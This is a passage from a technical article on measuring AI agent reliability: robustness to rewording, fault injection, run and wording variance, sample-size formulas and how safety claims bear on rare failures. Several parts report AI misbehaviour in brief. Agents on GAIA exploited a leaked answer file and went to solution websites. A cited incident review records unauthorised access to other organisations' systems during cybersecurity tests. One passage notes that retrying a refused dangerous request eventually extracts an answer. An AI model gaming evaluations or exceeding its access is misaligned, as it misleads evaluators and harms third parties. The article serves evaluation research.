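### Prompt robustness

The score for rewording compares two averages:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original wording, 1)

Robustness to rewording ranges from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA, a wider spread than for faults or changed formats, excluding one outlier. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench when requests were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slightly different reading of the request has a limited effect. On GAIA, a different reading can lead to a different web search, and every later step builds on the results.

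The paraphrases are rough. GPT-4o was instructed to imitate real typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information. A filter then removed only formatting remnants and texts of fewer than ten characters. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of the paraphrases names both France and Paris, which removes two of the steps the agent had to work out. It is therefore not an admissible rewording, and it probably makes the question easier. Other paraphrases may have lost information and made a question harder. The scores cannot show how often either happened.

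Changes in opposite directions also cancel out, as they do in Brittlebench's averages. A hypothetical agent might solve tasks 1 to 6 of ten in the original wording, and tasks 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 in the paraphrases. Its prompt robustness would be a perfect 1, although six results changed.

The cap at 1 creates a bias the other way. Suppose that rewording has no effect on a second invented agent, but that chance makes its measured accuracy either 55 or 65 percent, with equal probability, each time someone runs the benchmark. Running the original prompts and the paraphrases once each then gives four equally likely pairs of accuracies. In two of them the accuracies are equal and the score is 1. In the third, the paraphrases get 65 percent and the originals 55, so the ratio is 1.18 and the cap reduces it to 1. In the fourth, the paraphrases get 55 percent and the originals 65, so the score is 0.85.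 The average score is 0.96, although an agent unaffected by rewording should score 1.

The size of the bias depends on the number of results. For GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, the run variance implied by its consistency score would lower the expected value to about 0.97 even if rewording had no effect. On GAIA, which has more than six times as many tasks, the expected value for GPT-5.5 would be 0.98 or 0.99. Scores slightly below 1 are therefore weak evidence of sensitivity. GPT-5.2's score of 0.872 corresponds to 41 successes on paraphrases against 47 on the originals, out of 78 each. Chance alone would produce a drop of that size in about one of every twenty comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 0.69 on GAIA is far too low to be explained by chance, though paraphrases that damaged the question could account for some of the shortfall.

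### How many runs each paraphrase received

Rabanser and colleagues do not state how often they ran each paraphrase, but their total number of runs provides indirect evidence. *New Paper*, their blog post announcing the preprint, reports about 500 benchmark runs for 14 models. If a benchmark run is one pass through all the tasks, running five paraphrases five times each, for 14 models on two benchmarks, would have needed 700 passes for the paraphrases alone. The reported total averages about 18 passes for each model and benchmark, which had to cover the repetitions, paraphrases, faults and changed formats.

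The most natural reading is that each paraphrase was run once. The later airline figures suggest even fewer runs per task, because 41 successes out of 78 means three results per task under rewording, either from three paraphrases run once each or from one paraphrase run three times.

The study has enough runs to estimate the average effect of rewording but too few to estimate the wording variance, so its results cannot be used to calculate the three-part decomposition.

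### Faults and changed formats

Nearly every agent coped with the injected faults. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy. The other, which solves a third of the tasks, kept 62 percent. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents handle real technical failures better than a change of phrasing.

The comparison is less surprising given how the fault injector works. It triggers a fault on 20 percent of calls. In the published pseudocode, the program around the tool then retries up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, before the agent receives an error. Only 2.1 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore return an error to the agent, and an agent that makes ten calls has about a 19 percent chance of receiving at least one. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, most runs in the fault condition contained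 no fault that the agent could see, and a score near 1 was almost guaranteed.

The changed formats also did little harm, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00 on GAIA. On τ-bench, only the tools change. An agent might see "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", or 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. On GAIA, the question can change too. It may appear in lower case with "please" and "thank you" added, so the condition overlaps with rewording. The researchers say they tested only a narrow range of the changes an agent would meet in use.

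These high scores affect the study's main conclusion, that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and one measure of predictability. Robustness is itself an average of three parts, two of which were already close to their maximum, so some of the slow progress is a result of how the score is calculated. The consistency figures are better evidence for the conclusion because they had room to improve and GPT-5.5 still has one of the lowest on GAIA.

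### The scaffold's part in the results

While preparing the final version, the Princeton researchers found that the GAIA scaffold had been leaking answers. The folder that agents could open contained a file with the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host the solutions. Such leaks can make an agent look inconsistent if it finds the answer in only some runs, or dependable if it always finds it. The researchers closed all three routes.

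They also found that the agent failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked a software component. These failures were repeatable, and rewording the tasks would not have prevented them, so tests that only repeated or paraphrased the tasks would have classed them as a capability limit. Finding the cause required inspecting the scaffold.

### Stated limitations and two objections

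Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations besides the temperature. They used only two benchmarks, with a single scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Other researchers might also reasonably choose different metrics. The team plans to test scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

They also answer two objections. One is that a separate measure of reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They grant this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from it and that harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones agents have mastered. Until agents stop failing, accuracy does not show whether they fail on the same tasks each time. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.5 solves more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro (62.8 against 52.5 percent) but is less consistent (0.60 against 0.73).

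The other objection is that reliability in their sense is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but useless. They reply that users of the framework can drop or reweight any dimension that doesn't suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it weakens the single overall score, because the ranking then changes with the weights and there is no particular reason to treat any one version as the ranking of reliability.

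Consistency also matters less if an agent can tell when it is about to fail. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they are not noticeably better at giving lower confidence to the tasks they fail, and some recent models are worse at it. An operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs this ability more than accurate average confidence.

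### The intraclass correlation

A different way to summarise repeated runs is the intraclass correlation, which measurement researchers have long used to compare examiners. For pass-or-fail results with one wording per task, it is the share of the variance that lies between tasks:

intraclass correlation = task variance / (task variance + run variance)

A value of 1 means each task has the same outcome on every run, while a value of 0 means the tasks do not differ and results vary only by chance.

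The dashboard has enough data to compute it. Run variance is (1 − outcome consistency)/4, multiplied by K/(K − 1) to correct for the limited number of runs. Total variance is accuracy times one minus accuracy. With K = 5 runs per task, this gives 0.47 for GPT-5.5 on GAIA, 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and between 0.41 and 0.77 across all 15 agents. Other measurements on the same benchmark range from 0.30 to 0.77.

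A low value means that an evaluator needs many runs to learn which tasks an agent finds hard. If ρ is the correlation for single runs, the correlation for averages of k runs is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

To reach 0.9, an evaluator needs three runs per task when ρ is 0.77, but 21 when it is 0.30. The estimate of ρ settles after about 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones, so three or even five runs give only a rough value.

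The intraclass correlation is a poor measure of how steady an agent is, because it depends on the choice of tasks. If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task of an easy benchmark, its run variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Its success rate is the same on every task, so the task variance and the correlation are both zero. If harder tasks replace half of these, and the agent succeeds on them 20 percent of the time, the run variance on each hard task is 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.16. The agent is as steady as before, but its success rate now differs between tasks, so the task variance rises to 0.09 and the correlation to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.36.

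Suppose the same example runs in reverse, so that the agent improves from 20 to 80 percent on the hard tasks. Its accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent, but its correlation falls from 0.36 to zero. Anyone who trusted a gain in accuracy only when the correlation also rose would reject this improvement. Outcome consistency stays at 0.36 (the match with the initial correlation is a coincidence), which correctly shows that the agent is as steady as before. The correlation is useful for planning how many runs a given set of tasks needs, but run variance is better for comparing agents across benchmarks.

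### Two trials per condition

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repetition, rewording and faults in one design, which Rabanser and colleagues did not do. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o attempted 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task appeared at three levels of rewording, with and without faults, in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures. Each combination had two runs, for 480 runs per model. Further tests of single fault types brought the total to 1,280.

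Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 percent (155 of 160) with the original wording to 88.1 percent (141 of 160) at the strongest level of rewording, a larger drop than run-to-run variation would plausibly produce. Wording may not have caused the whole drop. The strongest level adds irrelevant details and has the user correct a mistake partway through the request, and having to keep track of the correction makes the task harder.

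Two runs are the minimum for separating run variance from wording variance. Over several hundred tasks they would give a good average of both, but over 20 tasks they can reliably detect only large differences. Gupta concludes that the simpler scaffold is more robust because, at the strongest level of rewording, Gemini succeeded in 90.0 percent of runs with it and 86.3 percent with the other. With 80 runs each, that is 72 successes against 69, and chance would often produce a gap of three.

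Two runs give little information about an agent's success probability on a single task. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success passes both runs a quarter of the time, and two successes are compatible with a success probability as low as 22 percent. With only two runs per task, estimating how often the agent would succeed three or more times in a row also requires assumptions about how success probabilities differ between tasks.

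### Noise from the grader

All of these figures are calculated as if every grade were correct, but when a language model does the grading, variation in its grades adds to variation in the agent's behavior. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Apple whose grading helps separate the two. In its 258 scenarios, agents receive photos and screenshots from a simulated user and act on them with more than 500 software tools. The best of 12 models succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios.

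A program scores each run by comparing the final state of the simulated phone with the expected one. One language model judges whether the agent did the task correctly, and another judges whether the simulated user behaved coherently. The program gives the same score whenever the final state is the same, so differences in that score between runs must come from the agent, the user or the environment. The second model can flag runs in which the user behaved incoherently. When those runs are excluded, the remaining variation comes mostly from the agent.

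The program and the judge that grade the agent can disagree for reasons other than grader noise, because the program checks the result while the judge also considers how the agent reached it. Ma and colleagues traced 53 percent of failures to agents that followed the right procedure but misread an image. A judge that looks mainly at the procedure could pass such a run every time, which would be a consistent error rather than noise.

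To measure a judge's noise, an evaluator can store each finished run and have the judge grade it twice. Suppose an agent does a task correctly every time, but the judge passes a correct run only 90 percent of the time. With one verdict per run, this agent looks the same as one that fails a tenth of its runs under a perfect judge. With two verdicts per stored run, the unreliable judge's verdicts differ on 18 percent of the runs, while the perfect judge's never differ. A second verdict also takes much less work than a second run, because the agent does not have to repeat the task.

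## Designing an evaluation for the question it must answer

Extra runs, input wordings and verdicts from a judge all come out of the same budget. No one way of dividing it suits every purpose, so an evaluator has to decide what the result is for before deciding what to repeat.

### Five questions, five designs

| Question | Vary | Hold fixed | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two agents is better on this benchmark? | The agent, with several runs of each | Tasks, wordings, limits on time and tokens, grader | Average difference per task, with an interval |
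| How will the agent do for varied users? | Tasks and wordings, both drawn at random from realistic ones | Model, scaffold and temperature, as in actual use | Average success rate, with an interval that covers the choice of tasks and wordings |
| How does it do under its worst wording? | Wordings, as widely as possible | Tasks, their meaning, and the settings in actual use | Success rate of the worst wording in new runs, and how many wordings the evaluator tried |
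| Does it succeed every time? | Runs, with new seeds and normal server load | Task, wording and settings | pass^k, with k matched to how often people will rely on it |
| What can it do at best? | Prompts, scaffolds, token budgets, number of attempts | Tasks and grader | pass@k, the success rate of guessing, and every set-up tried |

Which model ranks higher can depend on the question the evaluation must answer. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second has a higher average success rate, 50 percent against 10, and a higher pass^5, 50 percent against almost zero. But if a program can recognise a correct solution and the operator can run 50 attempts per task, the first model solves more than 99 percent of the tasks and the second still solves half.

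Even "every time" is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies whether users will repeat the same wording. Agent C from the earlier example succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of the wordings and 30 percent on the other half. Its chance of three successes in a row is 38 percent if the wording stays the same and 22 percent if each run uses a new random wording. Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs than estimating either of these probabilities.

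### How precise is an average score?

Suppose an evaluator tests N tasks, writes K separate rewordings for each one, and runs each rewording R times. If the tasks and wordings are random samples, the variance of the average score is

task variance / N + wording variance / (N × K) + run variance / (N × K × R)

All three terms shrink as N grows. An evaluator who cares only about these particular tasks can leave out the first term, because the choice of tasks then adds no randomness.

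Many benchmarks instead put every task into the same few templates, such as "Answer the following question" or "You are a helpful assistant". Part of the wording variance is then a shift that all tasks share, and the rest depends on the task. With V templates, the variance becomes

task variance / N + shared wording variance / V + task-specific wording variance / (N × V) + run variance / (N × V × R)

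The second term does not contain N, so adding tasks cannot reduce it. For example, an agent might have a task variance of 0.10, a run variance of 0.10 and a wording variance of 0.04, of which 0.0004 is shared across tasks, so that switching templates moves the whole benchmark score by a standard deviation of two points. With one template and one run for each of 100 tasks, the standard error is 5.3 points, and ignoring the shared term gives nearly the same result, 4.9. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 2.1 points, but ignoring the shared term gives 0.5. Dividing those 10,000 tasks among five templates would lower the standard error to 1.0 with no extra runs.

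Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, derives a longer version of this formula that also covers judges and temperatures. He demonstrates the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When one judge model with one prompt replaced the voters, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the target value about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts, while the additional comparisons narrowed the intervals around the result for the single judge and prompt used.

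Scaffolds can have a similar effect. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he also included variation between tasks and how each model's score depends on the scaffold, the intervals separated none of the pairs. These wider intervals are right for a claim about which model is better in general, but too wide for a company that will use exactly the tested scaffold, because it doesn't need to count variation between scaffolds.

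### Ten runs on one task

The trade-off between wordings and runs is easiest to see on one task. Agent C has a wording variance of 0.09 and a run variance of 0.15. With K wordings and R runs of each, its average score on the task has an error variance of 0.09/K + 0.15/(K × R). Ten runs allow four designs:

| Design | Error variance | Standard error | Separates wording from run variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
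| 10 wordings, 1 run each | 0.024 | 15 points | No |
| 5 wordings, 2 runs each | 0.033 | 18 points | Yes |
| 2 wordings, 5 runs each | 0.060 | 24 points | Yes, but from only two wordings |
| 1 wording, 10 runs | 0.105 | 32 points | No |

The contribution of run variance is 0.015 in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs. The designs differ in how far they average out the effect of wording, so a new wording always makes the average at least as precise as another run of an old wording would. By the same argument, a new task makes a benchmark average at least as precise as a new wording of an old task would. This assumes that every run takes the same resources, and it ignores the work of writing new tasks and wordings and checking their meaning.

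The design with ten wordings and one run each estimates the average most precisely but is useless for diagnosis, because telling agents A, B and C apart takes at least two runs per wording. Seven wordings with two runs each would match that precision but require 14 runs instead of ten.

A diagnosis also needs many tasks. With five wordings and two runs of each on a single task, the corrected estimate of agent A's wording variance has a standard deviation of 0.11, although the true value is zero. That is larger than the wording variance of 0.09 that the evaluator would be trying to detect in agent C. Averaging over 100 similar tasks reduces the standard deviation to about 0.01.

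A sensible compromise is to run every wording of each task once and repeat the runs only for a random subset of tasks. With 500 tasks in five wordings, the first pass takes 2,500 runs. A second run of every wording for 100 of the tasks adds 500 runs and gives usable estimates of both run variance and wording variance.

### Paired comparison

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract their results task by task before averaging. This is called a paired comparison. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two agents' success probabilities on task i, and each agent has R runs per task, then

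variance of the difference = (1/N) × [variance of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over tasks + (run variance of A + run variance of B) / R]

Wang calls the first part data noise, because it comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The second part is prediction noise, which comes from variation between repeated runs and is the only part that more runs reduce. A task that is equally hard for both agents adds nothing to the data noise, since aᵢ − bᵢ is zero.

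Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error of its score is 4 points. If two such models' scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 6 points, and a gap must be at least 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the models' results on each problem or averaging many answers per problem lowers that threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

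Pairing or averaging alone helps much less than using both, because each removes a different part of the noise. Suppose half of each model's variance comes from variation between runs and half from problem difficulty, and the same problems are hard for both models. Pairing then removes the variance from difficulty, and averaging removes the variance from runs. Either method alone reduces the standard error only by a factor of 1.4.

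The same approach worked in a comparison of two training methods on SWE-Bench-Verified. With paired results and one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. After averaging over five successive versions of each model, it was 3.5 standard errors.

Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, for evaluators who have only one run per task. The standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N). For two agents that solve about half of 500 tasks, this is 2.2 points, so a lead below about 4.4 points is not significant. The rule fails for models that mostly guess and for some systems with nearly deterministic output.

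A paired comparison requires giving both agents the same prompt wordings as well as the same tasks. A template that lowers both agents' scores by three points then leaves the difference between them unchanged. If a template lowers only one agent's score, the difference includes that effect, and the evaluator needs several templates to average it out.

### How many runs to detect a difference

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times to run the whole benchmark for each agent before a real improvement is likely to show up. If σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark score between runs and Δ is the true difference, the number of runs per agent is

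n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting half that difference takes four times as many, 36. For two agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, that is 9,000 and 36,000 runs of individual tasks.

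The number of runs needed depends heavily on σ, which an evaluator seldom knows well. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs at the lowest observed σ, 0.7 points, and 51 at the highest, 1.8 points. Ten trial runs are enough to estimate σ only to within about 25 percent, so when the estimate is 9 runs, the number needed could be anywhere from 5 to 14.

Pairing would not reduce these numbers. Every run uses the same tasks, so σ already excludes differences in task difficulty. For the same reason, the calculation applies only to these 500 tasks. Wang argues that most evaluators want to measure an underlying ability, and that an interval based only on repeated runs is too narrow for that purpose.

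Suppose the difference between two agents' success probabilities varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. If an evaluation uses 500 tasks, its estimate of the average difference across all tasks of this kind will have a standard error of 0.9 points, even with unlimited runs per task. Reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take about 3,100 tasks. With enough runs and tasks, even a difference between 60 and 61 percent becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator also has to decide how large a difference matters.

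### How many rewordings

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for choosing how many prompt rewordings to use. The evaluator first picks a margin of error (they suggest one percentage point with 90 percent confidence) and defines which changes to the prompt preserve its meaning. A cheap reference model then answers the benchmark under 100 rewordings, and its average score is treated as the true value. The evaluator draws many smaller samples from the 100 and finds the smallest size at which the sample average and variance nearly always stay within the margin. Finally, the evaluator tests every model on that many rewordings and reports the distribution of its scores.

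They applied this to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three sets of questions. The number of rewordings required depended on both the model and the benchmark. Estimating the average score to within one point at 90 percent confidence takes roughly 2.7 × s² rewordings, where s is the standard deviation, in points, of scores across rewordings. That is 11 rewordings when s is 2 and 68 when s is 5.

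The procedure underestimates the number of rewordings needed when that number is large, because a sample of 90 from a pool of 100 is bound to resemble the pool. It also requires a reference model at least as sensitive as the models under test. A small Llama model gave a safe upper limit for a larger one, but this is weak evidence that it would do so for models from other developers. Running an agent on 100 rewordings of a whole benchmark may be too expensive even with a cheap model.

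Messing recommends running a small pilot study in which every factor varies, then calculating where additional calls would reduce the error most. He tested this on 200 questions from MMLU by comparing three plans with equal budgets. In the first, he asked each question three times in one wording, and the error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the pilot-based plan. In the second, he asked each question once, and the error stopped falling when there were no new questions left. The pilot-based plan also began with new questions, but then added new wordings. At the larger budgets, this brought its error down to about half that of the second plan, although wording accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variance in the pilot.

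That small share depends on which prompts count as rewordings. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter and so led to many cut-off replies. Including it and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70 percent. An evaluator therefore has to decide which wordings to allow before calculating how many to use.

When language models act as judges, adding more judges may be the best use of an evaluation budget. On AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models' replies are safe, the choice of judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average score, while the main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. The largest design cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only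 another 5 percent. These shares come from short answers to questions and may be quite different for agents graded by a program, so evaluations of those agents need their own pilot.

### Reporting the best of several prompts

Developers often try several prompts and report the highest score. Even if all the prompts are equally good, chance will inflate that score on average. The expected inflation is the standard deviation of one score multiplied by the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of prompts. This maximum is 1.16 for five prompts and 1.54 for ten. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best of ten equally good prompts will look 2.3 points better than it is on average, which is about the size of many reported improvements.

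The inflation from reporting only the best score grows with the number of attempts and the noise in each score. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4 and published only the best result. Using a sample of 4,676 comparisons, Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add 56 points to a model's rating with one judge and one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce this to 32 points.

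Choosing the best prompt is legitimate when an operator intends to use it, but the score it was selected for should not be reused as an estimate of future performance. The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. Rerunning the original tasks removes the luck of the earlier runs, but the prompt may still happen to suit those tasks. When two agents are compared, each agent's prompt should be chosen from the same number of candidates.

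A single split wastes data and depends on which tasks end up in which half. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, therefore finish the search for prompts, freeze a shortlist, and then split a separate pool of tasks many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each prompt gets and the other supplies the scores. The final estimate is the average over the splits, and its confidence interval reflects the uncertainty in both the choice of prompt and the scores. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reporting the winning score could change whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

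This method estimates a weighted average of the shortlisted prompts' scores, which differs slightly from the score of the best prompt. For the statistical theory to hold, the weights have to change smoothly with the scores, so no prompt gets all the weight. With the setting in the main experiments, two prompts that score 70 and 60 percent get weights of about 52 and 48 percent. The estimate is then close to the unweighted average of the shortlist, which is too low for an operator who plans to use only the better prompt. A lower setting concentrates the weight on the leading prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity they estimate can differ from the performance of the prompt a developer would use.

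The same bias works in reverse for the worst wording. Agent A succeeds 60 percent of the time in every wording. If an evaluator tries ten wordings with five runs each, the worst will show a success rate of about 27 percent on average. To correct this, the evaluator should pick the worst wording and estimate its success rate from new runs alone. The result applies only to the worst wording found, and an untried wording may be worse.

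### What official guidance recommends

The main US guidance on this subject, NIST's AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026, as a set of voluntary and preliminary practices for evaluating language models and agents. The comment period closed on March 31, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final version may get a different number, because the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in November, is numbered SP 2400-801 as part of a new series.

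According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft lists the number of trials per test item as a setting and discusses it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft names the random sampling of replies and the choice of test items as two sources of variation. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, even though changing the format can shift results, and it discusses sensitivity analyses. Evaluators should consider publishing results for individual items as well as overall scores.

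The Princeton researchers, whose comment draws on an earlier version of their reliability study with 14 models, asked NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement, along with systematic rewording and a report of how much each task's result varies. Both positions are reasonable, but for different questions. Repeated runs are essential for measuring consistency or explaining failures. When estimating an average over many tasks, the number of runs is a matter of cost, and adding new tasks is often a better use of the budget.

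In July 2026, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), announced the first best-practice document from a network of ten government institutes. That document, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover agent evaluations, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. For agent evaluations, it refers readers to other work, including the study by Rabanser and colleagues and the NIST draft.

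### A reporting checklist

A report on an agent evaluation should state:

- the question, and the tasks, wordings and scaffolds to which the answer applies
- the number of tasks, wordings per task and runs per wording, and whether tasks share templates
- the model version, scaffold, temperature, seeds and limits on time or tokens
- who or what wrote the rewordings, and how the evaluator checked their meaning
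- the average score with an interval, and which sources of variation the interval covers
- for a comparison, the paired difference and the smallest difference the design could reliably detect
- task, wording and run variance, if the design includes repeated runs of each wording
- pass@k or pass^k with the value of k, if the claim is about the best case or about succeeding every time
- every prompt and set-up tried, and which data the evaluator used to choose among them
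- the result of each individual run, so that other people can recompute the figures

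## What each source of variation means for safety claims

A safety claim about an agent is a prediction about runs nobody has observed yet. To be checkable, it must specify a failure rate, the range of inputs the rate applies to, and the number of uses. For example, an airline might claim that over its customers' next 10,000 requests, its booking agent will refund the wrong person in at most 1 in 1,000 runs.

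Sampling noise makes the failure rate hard to estimate, and a failure that never occurred in testing can still occur in use. Computational nondeterminism has the same effects, and it also makes the measured rate depend on the servers and load used in the tests. Because of input sensitivity, a rate measured on some wordings may not hold for others. A capability limit can cause failures, as when an agent cannot calculate a refund. But some safety claims depend on a limit, such as the claim that an agent cannot write working attack code, and a better scaffold or a larger token budget may remove that limit.

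### Rare failures and many uses

If an agent fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, at least one failure in 10,000 uses is almost certain (99.995 percent), and the expected number of failures is ten. A test of 100 runs would show no failures 90 percent of the time.

The bound for repeated failures also works for repeated successes. If n independent runs contain no failures, failure rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95 percent confidence, so 3,000 clean runs support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 1,000. Supporting a claim that there will probably be no failures takes far more testing. For a 95 percent chance of no failures in 10,000 uses, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 195,000. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 584,000 clean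 runs, or 58 test runs per use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how rare a serious failure can be. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A random sample of 1,000 of these transcripts would have had about a 2 percent chance of including any of the three. The transcripts come from many different tests and models, so three in 141,000 is not a failure rate for Claude. The search also missed a set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

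### One wording repeated or many wordings once

The 3/n bound holds only for inputs like those the evaluator sampled. Suppose 1 wording in 1,000 always makes the booking agent fail and every other wording always works. Customers who choose their wordings at random will see a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the failure. Running 1,000 different random wordings once each raises that chance to 63 percent, and running 3,000 raises it to 95 percent.

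Testing a new wording on each run is at least as likely to find a failure as repeating one wording for the same number of runs. If the probability of failure, p, varies between wordings, then n runs of one randomly chosen wording will all succeed with probability equal to the average of (1 − p)^n. With a new random wording for each run, that probability is (1 − average p)^n, which is never larger because the average of an nth power is never smaller than the nth power of the average. Repeats become useful after a failure, because they show whether that wording always fails or the run was unlucky.

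All of this assumes that the evaluator draws wordings from the same range as the customers do. If the agent fails on a clumsy phrase that only a hurried person would type, even a million test wordings written by a language model may not include it.

### Failures with a common cause

Engineers often make a system safer by adding a second or third component that can take over from a faulty one. This works if the components fail independently. If three runs of an agent each fail 10 percent of the time and the majority decides, the system fails when at least two of them do:

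3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If an agent fails at random on 10 percent of runs, and the failures are independent, a majority vote of three runs cuts the failure rate to 2.8 percent. But if the wording of certain requests causes the failures, all three runs fail on the same requests and the rate stays at 10 percent. Real agents are probably somewhere in between. For example, if 1 percent of requests always fail and random failures on the rest bring the total to 10 percent, a vote of three lowers the rate to about 3.3 percent, and adding more votes can't lower it below 1 percent.

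Voting can also raise the failure rate, as it does for agent C from the earlier example, which succeeds 90 percent of the time in half of the wordings and 30 percent in the rest. Taking a majority of three votes lowers its failure rate from 10 to 2.8 percent in the good wordings but raises it from 70 to 78 percent in the bad ones, so its overall failure rate rises slightly above the original 40 percent. For agent A, which succeeds 60 percent of the time in every wording, voting lowers the failure rate from 40 to 35 percent. If each vote instead uses a new random wording, both agents fail 35 percent of the time.

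Copies of one model have the same weights, so they all tend to fail on any wording or situation that the model systematically gets wrong. Suppose an airline runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each handles one request a day. If requests fail independently at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten fail each day. If the failures instead come from an event that affects every copy, such as a change in the format of the fare rules, the airline might see no failures for 999 days and 10,000 on the next. The average is the same in both cases, but an airline that plans for ten failures a day is not prepared for 10,000.

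Using a different model for each vote should help, though it is hard to say how much. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter to the US government, says that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic get similar reliability scores. The benefit of voting depends on whether the models fail on the same tasks, which similar scores do not show. The letter also warns that when agents use each other's output, one agent's mistake can become a premise for the next.

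### Which remedies work for which source

Sampling noise and computational nondeterminism respond to most remedies in the same way, so the table treats them together.

| Remedy | Run-to-run variation | Input sensitivity | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a detected failure | Helps | Helps if the retry uses a different wording | No help |
| Majority vote before acting | Helps if most runs are right | Helps if the votes use different wordings and most of these work | No help |
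| Check or standardise the input | Little help | Helps if the standard wording works | Helps if the check recognises tasks that are too hard |
| Restrict the agent's scope | Limits the damage | Helps if the allowed inputs are well tested | Helps most |
| Human review before acting | Helps if the reviewer can see the error | Same | Same |

Retries work only if something catches the failure before it does harm. People with bad intentions can also retry. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time, and its replies are independent, someone who sends the request 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

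Standardising the input means rewriting every request in a fixed form, such as "cancel booking K7M2", before the agent sees it. This removes variation caused by wording, but makes every request depend on the one form chosen. Agent B always succeeds with 60 percent of wordings and always fails with the rest, so a badly chosen form would raise its failure rate from 40 to 100 percent. The operator can find out whether a form works with a few runs across several tasks.

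Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage from a failure, whatever its cause. An agent without a refund tool cannot send a refund to the wrong person, whether it errs because of sampling randomness, the wording of its input or limited capability.

Human review is useful because people usually have different blind spots from the model. The Princeton letter calls the human reviewer a backstop for unreliable agents. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's account of what it did can be misled by the same errors.

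### Forecasting failures that testing has not shown

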